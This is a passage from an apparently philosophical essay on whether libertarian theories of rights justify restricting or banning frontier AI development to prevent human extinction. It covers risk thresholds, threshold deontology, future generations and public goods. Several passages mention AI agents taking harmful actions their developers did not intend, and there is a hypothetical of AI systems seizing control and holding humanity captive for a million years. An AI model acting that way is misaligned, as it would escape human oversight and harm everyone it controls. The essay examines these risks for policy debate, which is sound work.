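Its value might be enormous. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. Suppose, very generously to the developers, that new models would cure all of it at once, and that a five-year ban would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction. The ban would then allow 50 million cancer deaths and prevent 80 million deaths on average. If it removed only half the risk, it would prevent 40 million deaths and do more harm than good. After eight years, a permanent ban would have allowed more deaths than it prevented.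 If the risk were 0.1%, even the five-year ban would do more harm than good, since it would prevent at most eight million deaths on average.

These figures overstate the case for AI in some respects. New treatments take years to test and distribute, and most people who die of cancer are old, while extinction would also kill children. However, the figures leave out every other benefit of AI and every other disaster. They suggest that Feinberg's rule can support an effective temporary ban, but a 1% risk does not automatically justify every proposed ban.

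A real law would also ban some harmless projects. If the state forbade training runs above a certain amount of computing power, some of the banned models would have been safe, just as some people can safely drive faster than the speed limit. Ferzan doubts that the state may punish such people merely because it can't write a more precise rule. The philosopher Antony Duff defends the punishment by arguing that a person whose conduct is safe may not know that he knows it is safe. Ferzan answers that sometimes he does, like a driver at a red light who can see for miles that no car is coming. If METR is right that present safety evidence is weak, no developer of a new frontier model can be that sure it is safe, so Duff's argument is more convincing for AI than for traffic lights.

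For misuse, Simester and von Hirsch add that the state should not blame one person for another's crime unless the first person was involved in a morally significant way, such as by advising the criminal. Selling a product can count as involvement if the product's core function is to cause harm. They contrast military flamethrowers with cars, which have legitimate uses. A general-purpose AI model resembles a car, while one trained specifically to design lethal viruses would resemble a flamethrower.

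### Imagined catastrophes

The table also shows a danger in Feinberg's rule. If a legislator looked only at average deaths, a 1 in 80 billion chance of extinction would be as bad as the chemical plant's risk, because both average 0.1 deaths. Hardly anyone could prove that their activity was safer than that. Someone could demand a ban on a novel because it might inspire a reader to found a murderous cult, or on a radio broadcast because it might attract hostile aliens.

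Supporters of the harm principle have faced this problem before. Harcourt argues that by the 1990s people could claim that almost any conduct they disliked was harmful, so the principle no longer excluded much. When Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close bars and liquor stores in 1998, campaigners cited property values and children, where an earlier generation might have cited sin. New York's mayor, Rudolph Giuliani, defended a crackdown on graffiti by placing graffiti on the same continuum as murder. When both sides claim to be preventing harm, the principle provides no way to decide between them. Ferzan thinks fear of future harm has now stretched the principle to breaking point.

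The natural defence is to require evidence that a danger is more than speculation before weighing how bad it would be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik holds that people should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, for instance because it fits what researchers already know or resembles something that has happened before. The measures should also be effective and proportionate to the threat.

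Loss of control over AI passes this test more easily than an attack by hostile aliens does. AI agents have already taken harmful actions that their developers did not intend, and developers are making them more capable. Many researchers who know the technology take the danger seriously, though their fear is weaker evidence than a demonstrated mechanism would be. A specific claim, such as a prediction that next month's model will kill everyone, would need its own evidence.

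Resnik allows that a threat may be plausible even if people think it almost impossible, so a legislator still has to decide when a plausible danger is too unlikely to matter. Neither Mill nor Feinberg gives a figure. The lack of a figure hardly matters for a 1% risk, but it would be a serious problem if the best estimate were one in a billion.

Another way to limit the objection is to let precaution be decisive only in the most extreme cases. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* attributes this view to Read and colleagues, who reserve decisive precaution for harm that is systemic and total. Human extinction would qualify, unlike bars and graffiti, however many harms their opponents could list. But an extinction that AI might have prevented would also qualify. Resnik wants people to apply precaution consistently, so a government that counts a plausible AI disaster must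 also count a plausible plague that only better AI could have stopped.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that people may sometimes ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. He limits this rule to cases in which nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the rejected options could end unacceptably, the threats are realistic, and people care little about any gains above what the cautious option guarantees. AI may meet the first three conditions, but a woman dying of a disease that AI might cure in time cares very much about the gains. Gardiner's rule would be easier to apply to a pause of a few months than to a ban lasting the rest of her life.

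## Whether rights give way to catastrophe

Nozick built his theory on side constraints but did not settle whether they are absolute. In a footnote to the chapter that introduces them, he wrote that he hoped "largely to avoid" the question of whether people may violate them to prevent "catastrophic moral horror" and, if so, what the resulting theory would look like.

Nozick hints at both answers in the same chapter. He wrote that no person's life can be morally outweighed by other people's, which seems to leave no room for an exception, since eight billion people are still separate people. But he also considered causing a person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering, and remarked that the constraint against this may not feel absolute when the sufferers are human.

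### How firm rights might be

If rights are absolute, no disaster justifies violating one. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". If rights are bounded, they are absolute in ordinary life but give way in an extreme emergency. If they can always be outweighed, as McCarthy believes, a large enough benefit may justify infringing a right even when there is no emergency.

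*The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren 2026, *Journal of Libertarian Studies*) uses a similar scheme. On the absolute view it describes, only a person's clearheaded and informed consent permits others to cross their boundaries. The bounded view adds three exceptions. A doctor may treat an unconscious airline passenger who cannot consent. Someone fleeing an axe murderer may cut across a neighbour's land. And people may cross boundaries to prevent an imminent catastrophe, such as when "Professor Evil" builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Natural-rights theorists disagree about the last two exceptions.

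Warren argues that Nozick held a weaker view than either of these, which Warren calls "restricted rights". Nozick's additional exceptions came from his principles of risk and compensation and had nothing to do with catastrophe. On Warren's account, rights as Nozick understood them could therefore give way in ordinary life.

Warren thinks such exceptions cannot be contained. Small changes in how much risk is acceptable, or how much compensation is just, lead to large changes in what a state may do, until rights are only one item in a calculation of costs and benefits. He finds support in Nozick's *The Examined Life* (1989), which approved of taxing people for social programmes they had not agreed to fund. Nozick also wrote there that it was unnecessary to decide whether laws against discrimination override a right or no such right exists. Warren takes this as an admission that rights no longer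 mattered to Nozick.

There is only weak evidence that the exceptions caused Nozick to change his mind. In 1989 he gave a different reason, that libertarianism had neglected the symbolic importance of a society officially showing its concern for a problem. In 2001 he said that he had never stopped calling himself a libertarian. Warren's own position also has a gap. He would allow force against "aggressive action", such as an armed robber entering a house, but not against known robbers who meet for pizza. He concedes that this standard does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, and training a frontier model is much more like a dangerous experiment than a burglary.

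Boaheng and Cooper (2011), in *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, also find that Nozick's later work conflicts with his earlier libertarianism, and they explore whether the footnote helps explain the conflict. They read it as acknowledging that violating rights is morally permissible in the face of catastrophic moral horror. This goes further than Nozick, who only raises the question there. A libertarian would also take a risk in relying on this reading, because an exception wide enough to cover ordinary social programmes would justify far more than preventing extinction.

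### Developers and bystanders

A government that only wants to stop a dangerous developer does not need to settle whether rights give way to catastrophe. If training a model imposes a large enough risk to violate people's rights, the developer has no right to continue, and officials who stop it with proportionate force do not violate the developer's rights. Someone who thinks rights are absolute can accept this as readily as they would accept disarming a man who is playing Russian roulette on a stranger.

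Warren thinks it is permissible to kill a mad scientist to save the world, but not to torture an innocent child because Martian blackmailers will otherwise destroy the world. Both acts would save the same number of people, but only the scientist is attacking them.

Libertarians need an exception to rights if they are to justify state coercion of people who endanger nobody. For example, a government might tax a baker to pay for AI inspectors, search the flat of a student who owns a powerful gaming computer, or order a bank's security engineer to spend two years testing AI models. On a strict libertarian view, these people own their money, homes and labour, and other people's need gives nobody a claim to that property. By Nozick's further-decision test, a company that has bought chips but planned no wrong belongs in the same group.

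Some people fall between the two groups. Nozick used the term "innocent shields" for people such as those strapped to the front of an aggressor's tank, whom defenders cannot avoid hitting if they hit the tank. He did not decide whether defenders may injure them. A hospital would be in a similar position if it kept its patients' records in the same data centre as a dangerous training run, and officials could stop the run only by cutting the building's power. They would harm the hospital as a side effect of stopping the developer, whereas they would be using the conscripted engineer as a tool. Nozick also pointed out that an aggressor's child is not a shield if someone tortures the child to make the parent stop. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher's family would not be shields if officials threatened them to make the researcher stop.

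The distinction between developers and bystanders depends on premise 2, that imposing a large enough risk violates or threatens a right. A libertarian who follows Rothbard in denying this would have to treat the developer as a bystander too. Only an exception for catastrophes could then justify stopping the developer before it attacked anyone.

### Rights with a threshold

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the case for an exception with an example in which a hidden nuclear device will kill ten, a thousand or a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would produce more good than harm, but many people find it absurd to say this of the torture when a million lives are at stake.

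A threshold deontologist holds that rights prevail until the consequences of respecting them become bad enough, after which the right act depends on the consequences. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, describes a closely related view on which it is wrong to kill one person to save one other, but may be acceptable to kill one to save a million.

The threshold can be fixed or can vary with the seriousness of the wrong. With a fixed threshold of a million lives, the government could not take $100 from the baker to save 900,000 people, yet it could torture somebody to save 1,100,000. A sliding scale avoids this result by requiring less to justify a small wrong than a grave one. The government might then be allowed to tax the baker to prevent a moderate disaster, but to conscript the engineer only to prevent a much larger one, and to torture somebody only to prevent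 one larger still.

A sliding scale is more sensible for policy, but libertarians may find it harder to accept. According to the encyclopedia, it may give the same answers as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on harm that the person acting causes. Sobel's illustrative ratio of twenty to one works this way. A libertarian who adopted such a scale to deal with AI would struggle to oppose small taxes for famine relief.

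A right may still have some force even when a catastrophe overrides it. The encyclopedia describes one view on which a person who justifiably breaks a duty must still apologise or pay compensation. The state would then owe the student for a broken door and the engineer for two years of lost earnings, and it could compensate them because, unlike the victims of extinction, they would be alive.

Nozick's argument that people lead separate lives supports absolute rights less than it seems to. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, praises his account of side constraints but finds an "illicit slide" from "to some extent" to "entirely" in the argument. Nozick tried to show that libertarian rights are supported by features of morality that most people accept, such as that nobody may sacrifice one person just because others would gain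 slightly more. But most people accept only that individuals have some protection against being used for others' benefit. They could agree that the engineer is not a resource for society to use as it likes, and still think that society may demand two years of his work to prevent extinction.

Nozick argued that any idea strong enough to resist maximising the total good must also be strong enough to support a libertarian ban on aggression. That does not follow in every case, because an idea might be strong enough to rule out sacrificing one person to save five but not to save eight billion. In the footnote, Nozick did not claim that the protection is complete. Arneson's criticism therefore weakens Nozick's case against everyday taxes more than his position on catastrophes, since Nozick left that question open.

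### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that nobody can justify setting the threshold at a thousand lives instead of 900 or 2,000. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore (2018) restates the objection as a charge that thresholds look foreign to deontology, added in desperation to escape counterexamples. Moore answers that whether this is so depends on a more basic issue about deontology.

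Whether a threshold fits naturally into a theory of rights depends partly on how a right affects the reasons against respecting it. If the reason to save lives always counts but a right usually outweighs it, the threshold is the point at which enough lives are at stake to outweigh the right. But some philosophers think that a right excludes certain reasons from consideration altogether. They would have to explain why the lives of 999 people do not count against the right when the lives of a thousand do.

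Not knowing where a threshold lies also matters less in extreme cases. Someone who cannot decide whether 10,000 or ten million lives must be at stake to justify conscription can still be sure that eight billion is enough.

Alexander also objects to what the theory implies just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives, and an official can save 999 people in danger only by killing an innocent man. He is not allowed to kill the man. But if he pushes one more person into danger, he is allowed to kill the man to save all thousand, so the theory seems to reward him for endangering someone.

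A threshold deontologist could refuse to count anyone whom the official endangered in order to reach the threshold. That removes the reward for endangering people, but it is still odd that a stranger who wandered into danger by accident could make the killing permissible. The best reply is that the reasons on each side are almost equally strong near the threshold, so one more life at risk can be enough to make the killing permissible. This reply works only if the reasons to save lives also count below the threshold.

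If AI threatens everyone, officials cannot put more people in danger, but they could still let the danger grow. A government that wanted the power to search homes might leave a reckless laboratory alone until the risk was high enough to justify the searches. A sensible exception to rights would therefore apply only when nothing else could avert the disaster. The government could not use it if stopping the laboratory would have been enough, because that would not have required coercing bystanders.

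Philosophers disagree about how people should reason once they have crossed the threshold. If they should simply maximise good consequences, the government might torture an engineer for information because that was slightly quicker than offering him a salary. The same condition, that officials use the least serious infringement that would work, rules this out. It does not ensure that they will give up their powers when the emergency ends.

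### A 0.1% chance of eight billion deaths

Threshold deontologists usually discuss disasters that are certain to happen unless someone prevents them. An AI disaster might not happen even if the state does nothing, so a threshold set as a number of deaths does not settle whether the state may act.

Suppose the state may conscript engineers if this is the only way to prevent one million certain deaths, and that without conscription there is a 0.1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is

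0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

This is eight times the threshold. If the threshold applies to expected deaths, the state may conscript the engineers. But a rule that requires at least a million deaths to be more likely than not would forbid conscription, because there is a 99.9% chance that AI will kill nobody.

| Danger | Expected deaths | Are a million deaths expected? | Are a million deaths likely? |
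|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million certain deaths | 1,000,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 60% chance of 1.5 million deaths | 900,000 | No | Yes |
| 0.1% chance of 8 billion deaths | 8,000,000 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 100,000 chance of 8 billion deaths | 80,000 | No | No |

If the threshold is measured in expected deaths, any chance of extinction of at least 1 in 8,000 reaches it, assuming conscription would eliminate the danger. If conscription only reduced the risk from 0.1% to 0.09%, it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, too few for the state to use it. A measure would have to remove at least an eighth of that 0.1% risk to pass. Ten measures that each removed a tenth of the original risk would all fail separately, yet together they would prevent eight million expected deaths. So the answer also depends on whether a court judges each measure alone or the whole programme.

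Expected deaths are a good guide when similar dangers occur many times. If a government ignored a thousand separate dangers, each with a 0.1% chance of killing a million people in a different city, it could expect to lose about a million people. Extinction can happen only once, so its expected deaths are not an average that anyone will observe.

Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that deontologists should not assume they can handle risk by multiplying probabilities by values. He thinks that someone who cannot know whether an act is in their power has different actions available from someone who can, so their choice is not simply a risk-weighted version of a choice under certainty. On this view, an official who conscripts engineers because of a 0.1% risk is taking two years of their lives to guard against something that will probably never happen, which is not the same act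 as saving eight million people.

But requiring the disaster to be more likely than not also has an absurd result, because the state would have to leave bystanders alone even if there were a 49% chance that everyone would die. If any chance of catastrophe triggered an exception to rights, however, the state could do almost anything.

If someone pointed a gun with one bullet in its thousand chambers at all of humanity, most people would want to stop him, even though the risk is only 0.1%. Stopping him requires no exception to rights, because he is imposing the risk. The example therefore does not show that anyone may conscript an engineer who is only a bystander.

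A libertarian who refuses to combine the claims of separate people would also find it awkward to add up expected deaths, but could compare individuals one at a time. At the earlier figure of ten million dollars for a life, a 0.1% risk of death is equivalent to losing $10,000, far more than the baker's $100 tax. But if the engineer had a 1% chance of being killed during his service, his burden would be larger than that of any person he was protecting. This comparison might justify the tax but not the conscription. The result would be the same if the danger threatened a village instead of the world, so the scale of extinction would give the state no additional power. The comparison would also treat the baker's right as something that another person's stronger claim can outweigh.

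Anyone who does use expected deaths also faces the problem of remote dangers that Feinberg's rule has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes it as a problem for both consequentialists and their opponents. In the example, an official who wanted to conscript people would only need to persuade a court that the chance of extinction was 1 in 8,000, which few people could tell apart from 1 in 80,000.

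### Huemer's argument for an intrusive state

Huemer wrote *The Case for Tyranny* because he found an argument against libertarianism that he thought was hard to answer. The argument is mainly about bystanders.

He concedes that freer societies have more crime. He thinks that the Soviet bloc had little because the state constantly spied on people, but that poverty and oppression vastly outweighed this advantage. Freedom was worth the extra crime because an individual criminal could kill a few thousand people at most. That would no longer be true once technology let anyone destroy the species.

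One of Huemer's readers suggested that people might use genetic engineering to make themselves less inclined to do evil. Huemer replied that people have already evolved to want to survive and learned from their culture not to murder, yet suicides and murders still happen. Evolution and culture make these acts rare, but not rare enough for humanity to survive if each of eight billion people could destroy it.

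Despite his title, Huemer does not defend tyranny. He describes his argument as one for "a pretty intrusive state" and says there is no interesting argument for sending people to concentration camps, banning criticism of the government or abolishing private property. After raising the possibility of constant monitoring, he leaves a space for a better alternative and asks readers to fill it in. He concludes that libertarians have a serious problem to which he knows no good answer, not that universal monitoring is justified. He does not discuss whether a theory of rights could permit such monitoring.

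Universal monitoring would mean searching billions of people who threaten nobody, so it would need an exception to their rights. If Huemer is right that humanity would be destroyed the day after everyone gained the power to destroy it, the disaster would be nearly certain, and the exception would apply under either rule in the table. But a government that started monitoring before such a technology existed would again be relying on a smaller probability.

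The state might also have a less intrusive option than watching everyone. Huemer thinks targeted restrictions have worked so far because few technologies could kill millions of people. As long as only a few companies can build the most dangerous AI models, a government could restrict just those companies. This would require no exception to their rights where the danger is loss of control, but it would where the danger is misuse, because Nozick's broad principle protects the developer in that case. If the state has to infringe somebody's rights, though, it is better to stop a few companies from releasing one kind of product than to take away everyone's privacy.

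Another reader objected that states are an existential risk too and might handle the problem worse than markets would. Huemer agreed that states are dangerous, but replied that the reader hadn't explained how to stop a deranged individual. He also doubted that markets would provide enough protection, because someone who prevents the destruction of the world benefits everyone else without being paid for it.

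Huemer's estimate of what is at stake also includes people who do not yet exist. If humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years, there will be

8,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion

future lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then cost 100 million lives on average. If these lives counted towards the threshold for conscription, a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction would be enough to reach it, instead of 1 in 8,000. A libertarian could reject the lower figure by denying that people who may never exist have any claim to be born.

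## Whether future generations have rights that extinction would violate

Huemer's figure of 100 trillion future lives is 12,500 times the number of people alive today. Arguments for preventing extinction often depend on numbers of this size. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen lists Derek Parfit, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord among the philosophers who think extinction matters so much because the future could contain so many flourishing lives. Other philosophers care more about conserving humanity itself.

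A libertarian who wants to use force on behalf of future generations must identify someone whom extinction would wrong, whereas a consequentialist can count future lives without asking whose rights are at stake. According to *Left-Libertarianism* (Vallentyne 2012), libertarians hold that people may enforce only duties owed to particular individuals. On this view, the state may not force an AI developer to fulfil an impersonal duty to keep humanity going, even if everyone has such a duty.

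### Rights that protect choices and rights that protect interests

Whether people not yet born can have rights depends partly on what a right is. On the choice theory, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, which the holder may insist on or waive. A boxer who enters the ring, for example, waives his opponent's duty not to hit him. On the interest theory, a right protects some part of the holder's wellbeing, whether or not the holder can exercise such control, so a baby can have a right not to be burned.

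Steiner and Vallentyne (2009) observe in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* that libertarians have always relied on the choice theory. Libertarians have also usually assumed that a person has rights only while they can make choices. On this assumption, someone who will be born in 2100 has no rights today, and neither do young children or the dead. Vallentyne (2011) finds in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* that Nozick took the choice theory for granted and never considered the alternative.

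The interest theory can more easily give rights to future people, because a person who will definitely exist will have interests that people can damage now. But Steiner and Vallentyne know of no libertarian who accepts the theory, because it would let others use force on a competent adult for his own good, for example to stop him smoking.

Vallentyne has proposed a compromise under which an act that affects someone's person or property wrongs them if they have validly refused it, or if they have not consented and it is against their interests. Stopping a smoker who has validly refused interference therefore wrongs him even if it benefits him, but a passer-by may push a woman out of the path of a truck she has not seen. Future people can neither consent nor refuse, so whether an act wrongs them depends on their interests.

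Even libertarians who care only about people alive today have a reason to want some such compromise, because extinction would kill hundreds of millions of children under five, and the strict choice theory gives them no rights. Nozick wrote that "an existing person has claims", and he seems to have included children. But Andersson (2007), in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick’s Entitlement Theory*, points out that Nozick tied rights to the capacity to shape one's life by an overall plan, which young children lack. She would extend self-ownership to anyone with the potential to become a moral agent. This protects babies but not people who have yet to be conceived, because nothing yet exists that could have that potential.

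### A time bomb for someone not yet born

Steiner and Vallentyne imagine a man who sets a bomb today that is certain to kill a woman who will come into existence tomorrow as a fully formed adult. On the strict choice theory, she has no rights when he sets the bomb, but she does have a right not to be killed when it explodes. They think he has at least arguably wronged her, though they leave the question open.

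The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* suggests that an act today can violate a right that someone will have only later, so future people do not need to have rights now. Feinberg argued similarly in a 1974 essay that future generations have "contingent" rights, which depend on their coming into existence. Nobody knows who will be alive in five centuries, but this does not make it permissible to harm them, just as a person may not throw bombs at human shapes in the distance even if he cannot tell who they are.

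The choice theory makes it harder to protect people born after the wrongdoer dies. A woman of twenty who discovers a bomb with a thirty-year timer can demand that the bomber disarm it, but if the timer is set for two hundred years, the victims will be born too late to demand anything of him. A libertarian who accepts the theory has to say that a bomber can avoid violating anyone's rights by choosing a long enough timer, which is hard to believe. An AI disaster in the next few decades would raise this difficulty less often, because many of the developers would still be alive.

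These later victims would add only modestly to the total. About 130 million babies are born each year. If a system released today killed everyone ten years from now, its victims would include up to 1.3 billion people born after its release, about a sixth as many as are alive now. They would all be under ten, so few of them, if any, would have rights under the strict choice theory.

### People who would never be born

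Almost all of Huemer's 100 trillion people would never be born if such a disaster happened. They raise a different problem from the bomber's victim, who exists when the bomb kills her. If extinction prevents a woman from being born in 2150, she never has choices or interests.

| Person | Choice theory | Interest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Adult alive today | Has rights | Has rights |
| Baby alive today | Has no rights yet | Has rights |
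| Someone born later and killed at 20 | Has rights by then, at least against people still alive | Has rights |
| Someone whom extinction prevents from being born | Never has rights | Never has rights |

Steiner and Vallentyne conclude that nobody owes a possible person a duty of justice to bring her into existence, however wonderful her life would be. A right to be born would be peculiar because, unlike most rights, it would have no victim when violated, since its holder would never exist.

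Feinberg tested this conclusion by supposing that the whole world converts to a religion that requires sexual abstinence, and that the species dies out within a few decades. He called this a deeply moving tragedy but was inclined to think that "it would violate no one's rights".

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, the view that acts should be judged by principles no one could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist may count only the last two.

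Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that this leaves out some of people's interests. They draw on Parfit's idea that existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. They agree that non-existence burdens no one, but argue that someone who chooses extinction disregards the people who would have been glad to be alive, and that withholding that benefit can wrong them.

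Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, a libertarian could not use their argument to justify force. If a drowning man has no enforceable claim to a stranger's help, a possible child can hardly have an enforceable claim to be conceived. Beard and Kaczmarek could treat possible people's claims as weaker than existing people's, since they do not think the two must be equivalent. But if the state could enforce these claims at all, it would have a reason to make unwilling couples have children, which would grossly violate the couples' self-ownership.

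A developer that causes extinction stops other people from having children, which goes beyond declining to create people itself. This wrongs the would-be parents, not the children they would have had.

### The non-identity problem

The non-identity problem casts doubt on whether people born after a dangerous decision have a straightforward complaint about it, because the decision may also be the reason they exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the problem became well known through the work of Parfit, James Woodward and Gregory Kavka in the early 1980s.

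Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so a change in when people conceive, or with whom, usually produces a different child. Large policies change many conceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home.

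Suppose a company releases an AI system in 2030 that puts a man out of work. He moves to another city, meets a woman there, and has a daughter with her in 2035. In 2055 the system kills the daughter. Without the release she would never have existed. If her twenty years were worth living, the release did not make her worse off than she would otherwise have been, so on the usual comparative definition it did not harm her. The company could say the same about many others born after 2030.

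Nozick gave a good answer to this kind of argument when discussing whether people may eat animals that farmers breed for food. He imagined a couple who have an extra child in order to eat it at age three, and who point out that the child would not otherwise have lived. He replied that an existing person has claims even against people who created him in order to violate those claims. By the same reasoning, the daughter's right not to be killed does not depend on why she exists.

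Other philosophers change the definition of harm. On a threshold account, an act can harm someone by causing her to exist below some decent level of wellbeing, even if she would not otherwise have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this approach for questions such as how much oil to leave in the ground. The account does not cover people who are never born, since they do not exist at any level of wellbeing.

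The rights of future people could matter a great deal in an existential catastrophe that people survived. Suppose AI systems took control of the world and held eight billion people captive at any one time for the next million years. Each captive would probably owe her existence to the takeover, but she would still be held by force. On the interest theory, about 100 trillion people would then have a complaint, compared with roughly eight billion if the same systems had killed everyone at once. So a libertarian who accepts the interest theory may be able to appeal to the enormous number of future people when a catastrophe would leave them captive, but not when it would prevent them from existing.

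### Leaving enough for others

The libertarian account of property may also imply duties to future generations. The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke held that people may take unowned land and other natural resources for themselves if they leave "enough and as good" for others. If those others include later generations, this condition, known as the Lockean proviso, limits what people may use up now.

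Some libertarians reject the proviso. Steiner and Vallentyne, who cite Rothbard as an example, object that on this view, one person would commit no injustice by destroying the world before others had appropriated any of it. The standard versions of the proviso do little more to prevent destruction, because they restrict only what people may own. A vandal may ruin unowned forests and seas as long as he does not claim them as his property.

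The philosopher Eric Mack showed why a limit on ownership is not enough. He described a group of people who form a ring around a woman without touching her. They don't claim the land, but she cannot leave without pushing against their bodies, which belong to them. Mack concluded that people may not use resources in ways that severely impair others' ability to act in the world. The left-libertarians Steiner and Vallentyne agree that use needs a limit, but they set a stricter one. They think everyone has a claim to an equally valuable share of natural resources.

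If those resources are worth V in total, and n people are alive now and m more will come into existence by natural forces, each person's share is

V ÷ (n + m)

In the example, ten people divide resources worth 90 units and hold nine each. When twenty more people arrive, each share falls to three, and the original ten must each give up or pay for the other six units. If the twenty never arrive, the original ten may keep all nine units each without taking anyone else's share. The rule therefore allows people to have no descendants, although it forbids them to leave a ruined planet to any descendants they do have.

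The proviso is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because Steiner and Vallentyne allow people to make up for the resources they use by leaving something else of value. They guess that the present generation leaves enough knowledge and technology to do so on average. An AI developer could use this argument to justify the electricity and water its data centres consume, but not to justify imposing a risk of death, because leaving people valuable technology does not entitle anyone to kill them.

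### What living people can claim

The rights of people alive today might still protect the future indirectly, for example through the rights of parents, most of whom care very much whether their children survive. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that under Nozick's theory mothers would own their children, because people own what they produce. Andersson reports that Nozick mentioned, without defending, the idea that something in children's nature prevents such ownership. A libertarian who holds that children have rights of their own does not need to treat the killing of a child as damage to a parent's property.

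Extinction could also violate the rights of living people who want to be parents, because self-ownership includes the freedom to have children with a willing partner. Suppose an AI system released a painless virus that made everyone sterile but killed nobody. The virus would not violate the rights of any possible child, but it would violate the rights of everyone it infected without their consent. Feinberg's religious converts end the species without violating rights because they all agree to it. Most people alive today have not agreed to end the species, so a libertarian could justify using force to stop the virus.

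Living people also have projects that would fail if humanity ended. A botanist might plant an oak wood that takes a century to mature, or a chemist might begin work on a cure that others must finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposed duty to past and present people not to wilfully destroy the conditions that such projects need. A libertarian may accept this as a moral duty but would find it hard to justify enforcing it, because nobody has a right that their projects succeed. A novelist, for example, may not compel anyone to read her books. The duty also covers only wilful destruction, and AI developers do not intend to cause extinction.

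Inheritance is a weak basis for future generations' rights against extinction, even though libertarians do enforce property rights. Standard libertarians have held that the dead have rights, chiefly the right to decide who inherits from them, but that the unborn have none. Steiner and Vallentyne think the dead have no rights either, but they allow a living owner to give away her car on the condition that it passes to the recipient when she dies, if the recipient is alive then. Extinction would prevent the transfer by killing the recipient, whose complaint about being killed would be much stronger than any complaint about the car.

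### Eight billion complaints

A libertarian case against causing extinction therefore rests mainly on the rights of people alive now, and partly on the rights of anyone born before the disaster. Those rights are enough to support a prohibition, because none of the five premises mentions the unborn. Each living person's complaint about the risk of being killed would be just as strong if humanity were certain to die out peacefully a century later.

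Leaving out possible people matters more when a government wants to coerce bystanders. Suppose universal surveillance would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. If Huemer's 100 trillion future people count, the surveillance would save ten billion lives on average, more than the present population, and hardly any sacrifice would seem too great. If only living people count, it would save 800,000, fewer than die on the world's roads in a year. Someone who believes in a catastrophe exception might still support the surveillance, but would have to weigh its drawbacks like those of any other large safety programme.

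On the same view, possible people have no veto, so if everyone alive knowingly accepted a 10% risk of extinction in return for longer lives, the developer could go ahead without violating anyone's rights. Many people who worry about extinction would not want the living to have this freedom. In practice, many adults would refuse the risk, and young children cannot consent to it.

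## Whether protection from AI belongs to national defence

A right not to be killed by AI differs from a right to be protected from it. Nozick and the anarchists agree that in a world without governments, people would have to buy protection much as they buy food. A libertarian who wants the state to guard everyone against AI therefore has to justify protecting people who have not paid and explain whose money the state may use.

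### How the minimal state comes to protect everyone

Nozick compared the minimal state with what he called an "ultraminimal state", which claims a monopoly on force, except in immediate self-defence, but protects only people who buy a policy from it. The minimal state protects everybody, as if the ultraminimal state also handed out tax-funded vouchers that people could spend only on protection.

Tax-funded protection looks redistributive, because some people pay for the safety of others. If the state may tax a rich man to protect a poor man from murder, it is hard to see why it may not tax him to feed the poor man. Nozick had heard the suggestion that a state could avoid the problem by funding itself with a lottery, but it would have no right to forbid private lotteries, and he saw no reason why its own would outsell them.

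Nozick answered that a payment is redistributive only if the reason for it is redistributive. A court that makes a thief return a purse is not redistributing wealth, even though money changes hands. The same reasoning covers the principle of compensation, which applies when the dominant protection firm stops outsiders from enforcing their rights by unreliable methods. The firm can compensate the people it disadvantages with free or cheap protection, and its customers pay for this because the ban makes them safer.

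According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's minimal state does not tax anyone, although some of his wording suggests that it does. Instead, it raises its prices and lets people decline to buy. In an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Mack describes this state as a business, with stockholders instead of voters and a chief executive instead of a president.

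Protection given as compensation has a narrow scope. A reader commenting on Mark Friedman's post *Justifying the Minimal State, Part II*, on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian, points out that Nozick's state protects non-payers against its own customers but not against other outsiders. If an AI developer were a customer, non-payers could still expect protection from the developer. If the developer were abroad, or had never bought a policy, the state would owe non-payers no protection. However, the state could not save its customers from extinction without also saving non-payers.

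### Why people might not pay to avoid extinction

Economists call such protection a public good. In *National Defense*, a chapter of *The Machinery of Freedom*, the anarcho-capitalist economist David Friedman (1995) gives the example of a dam that would stop a river from flooding a valley. The builder cannot protect only the farmers who pay. Each farmer may reason that if the others pay, he will be safe anyway, and if they do not, his share will not be enough. The dam may then go unbuilt, even though it is worth more to the farmers than it costs.

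Missile defence also protects people who haven't paid for it, because operators firing an interceptor a thousand miles from the target cannot tell which warheads are heading for paying customers. The economics site Econlib warns that people do not necessarily benefit from everything a government labels "defence". Some military spending adds nothing to security, and some provokes new enemies.

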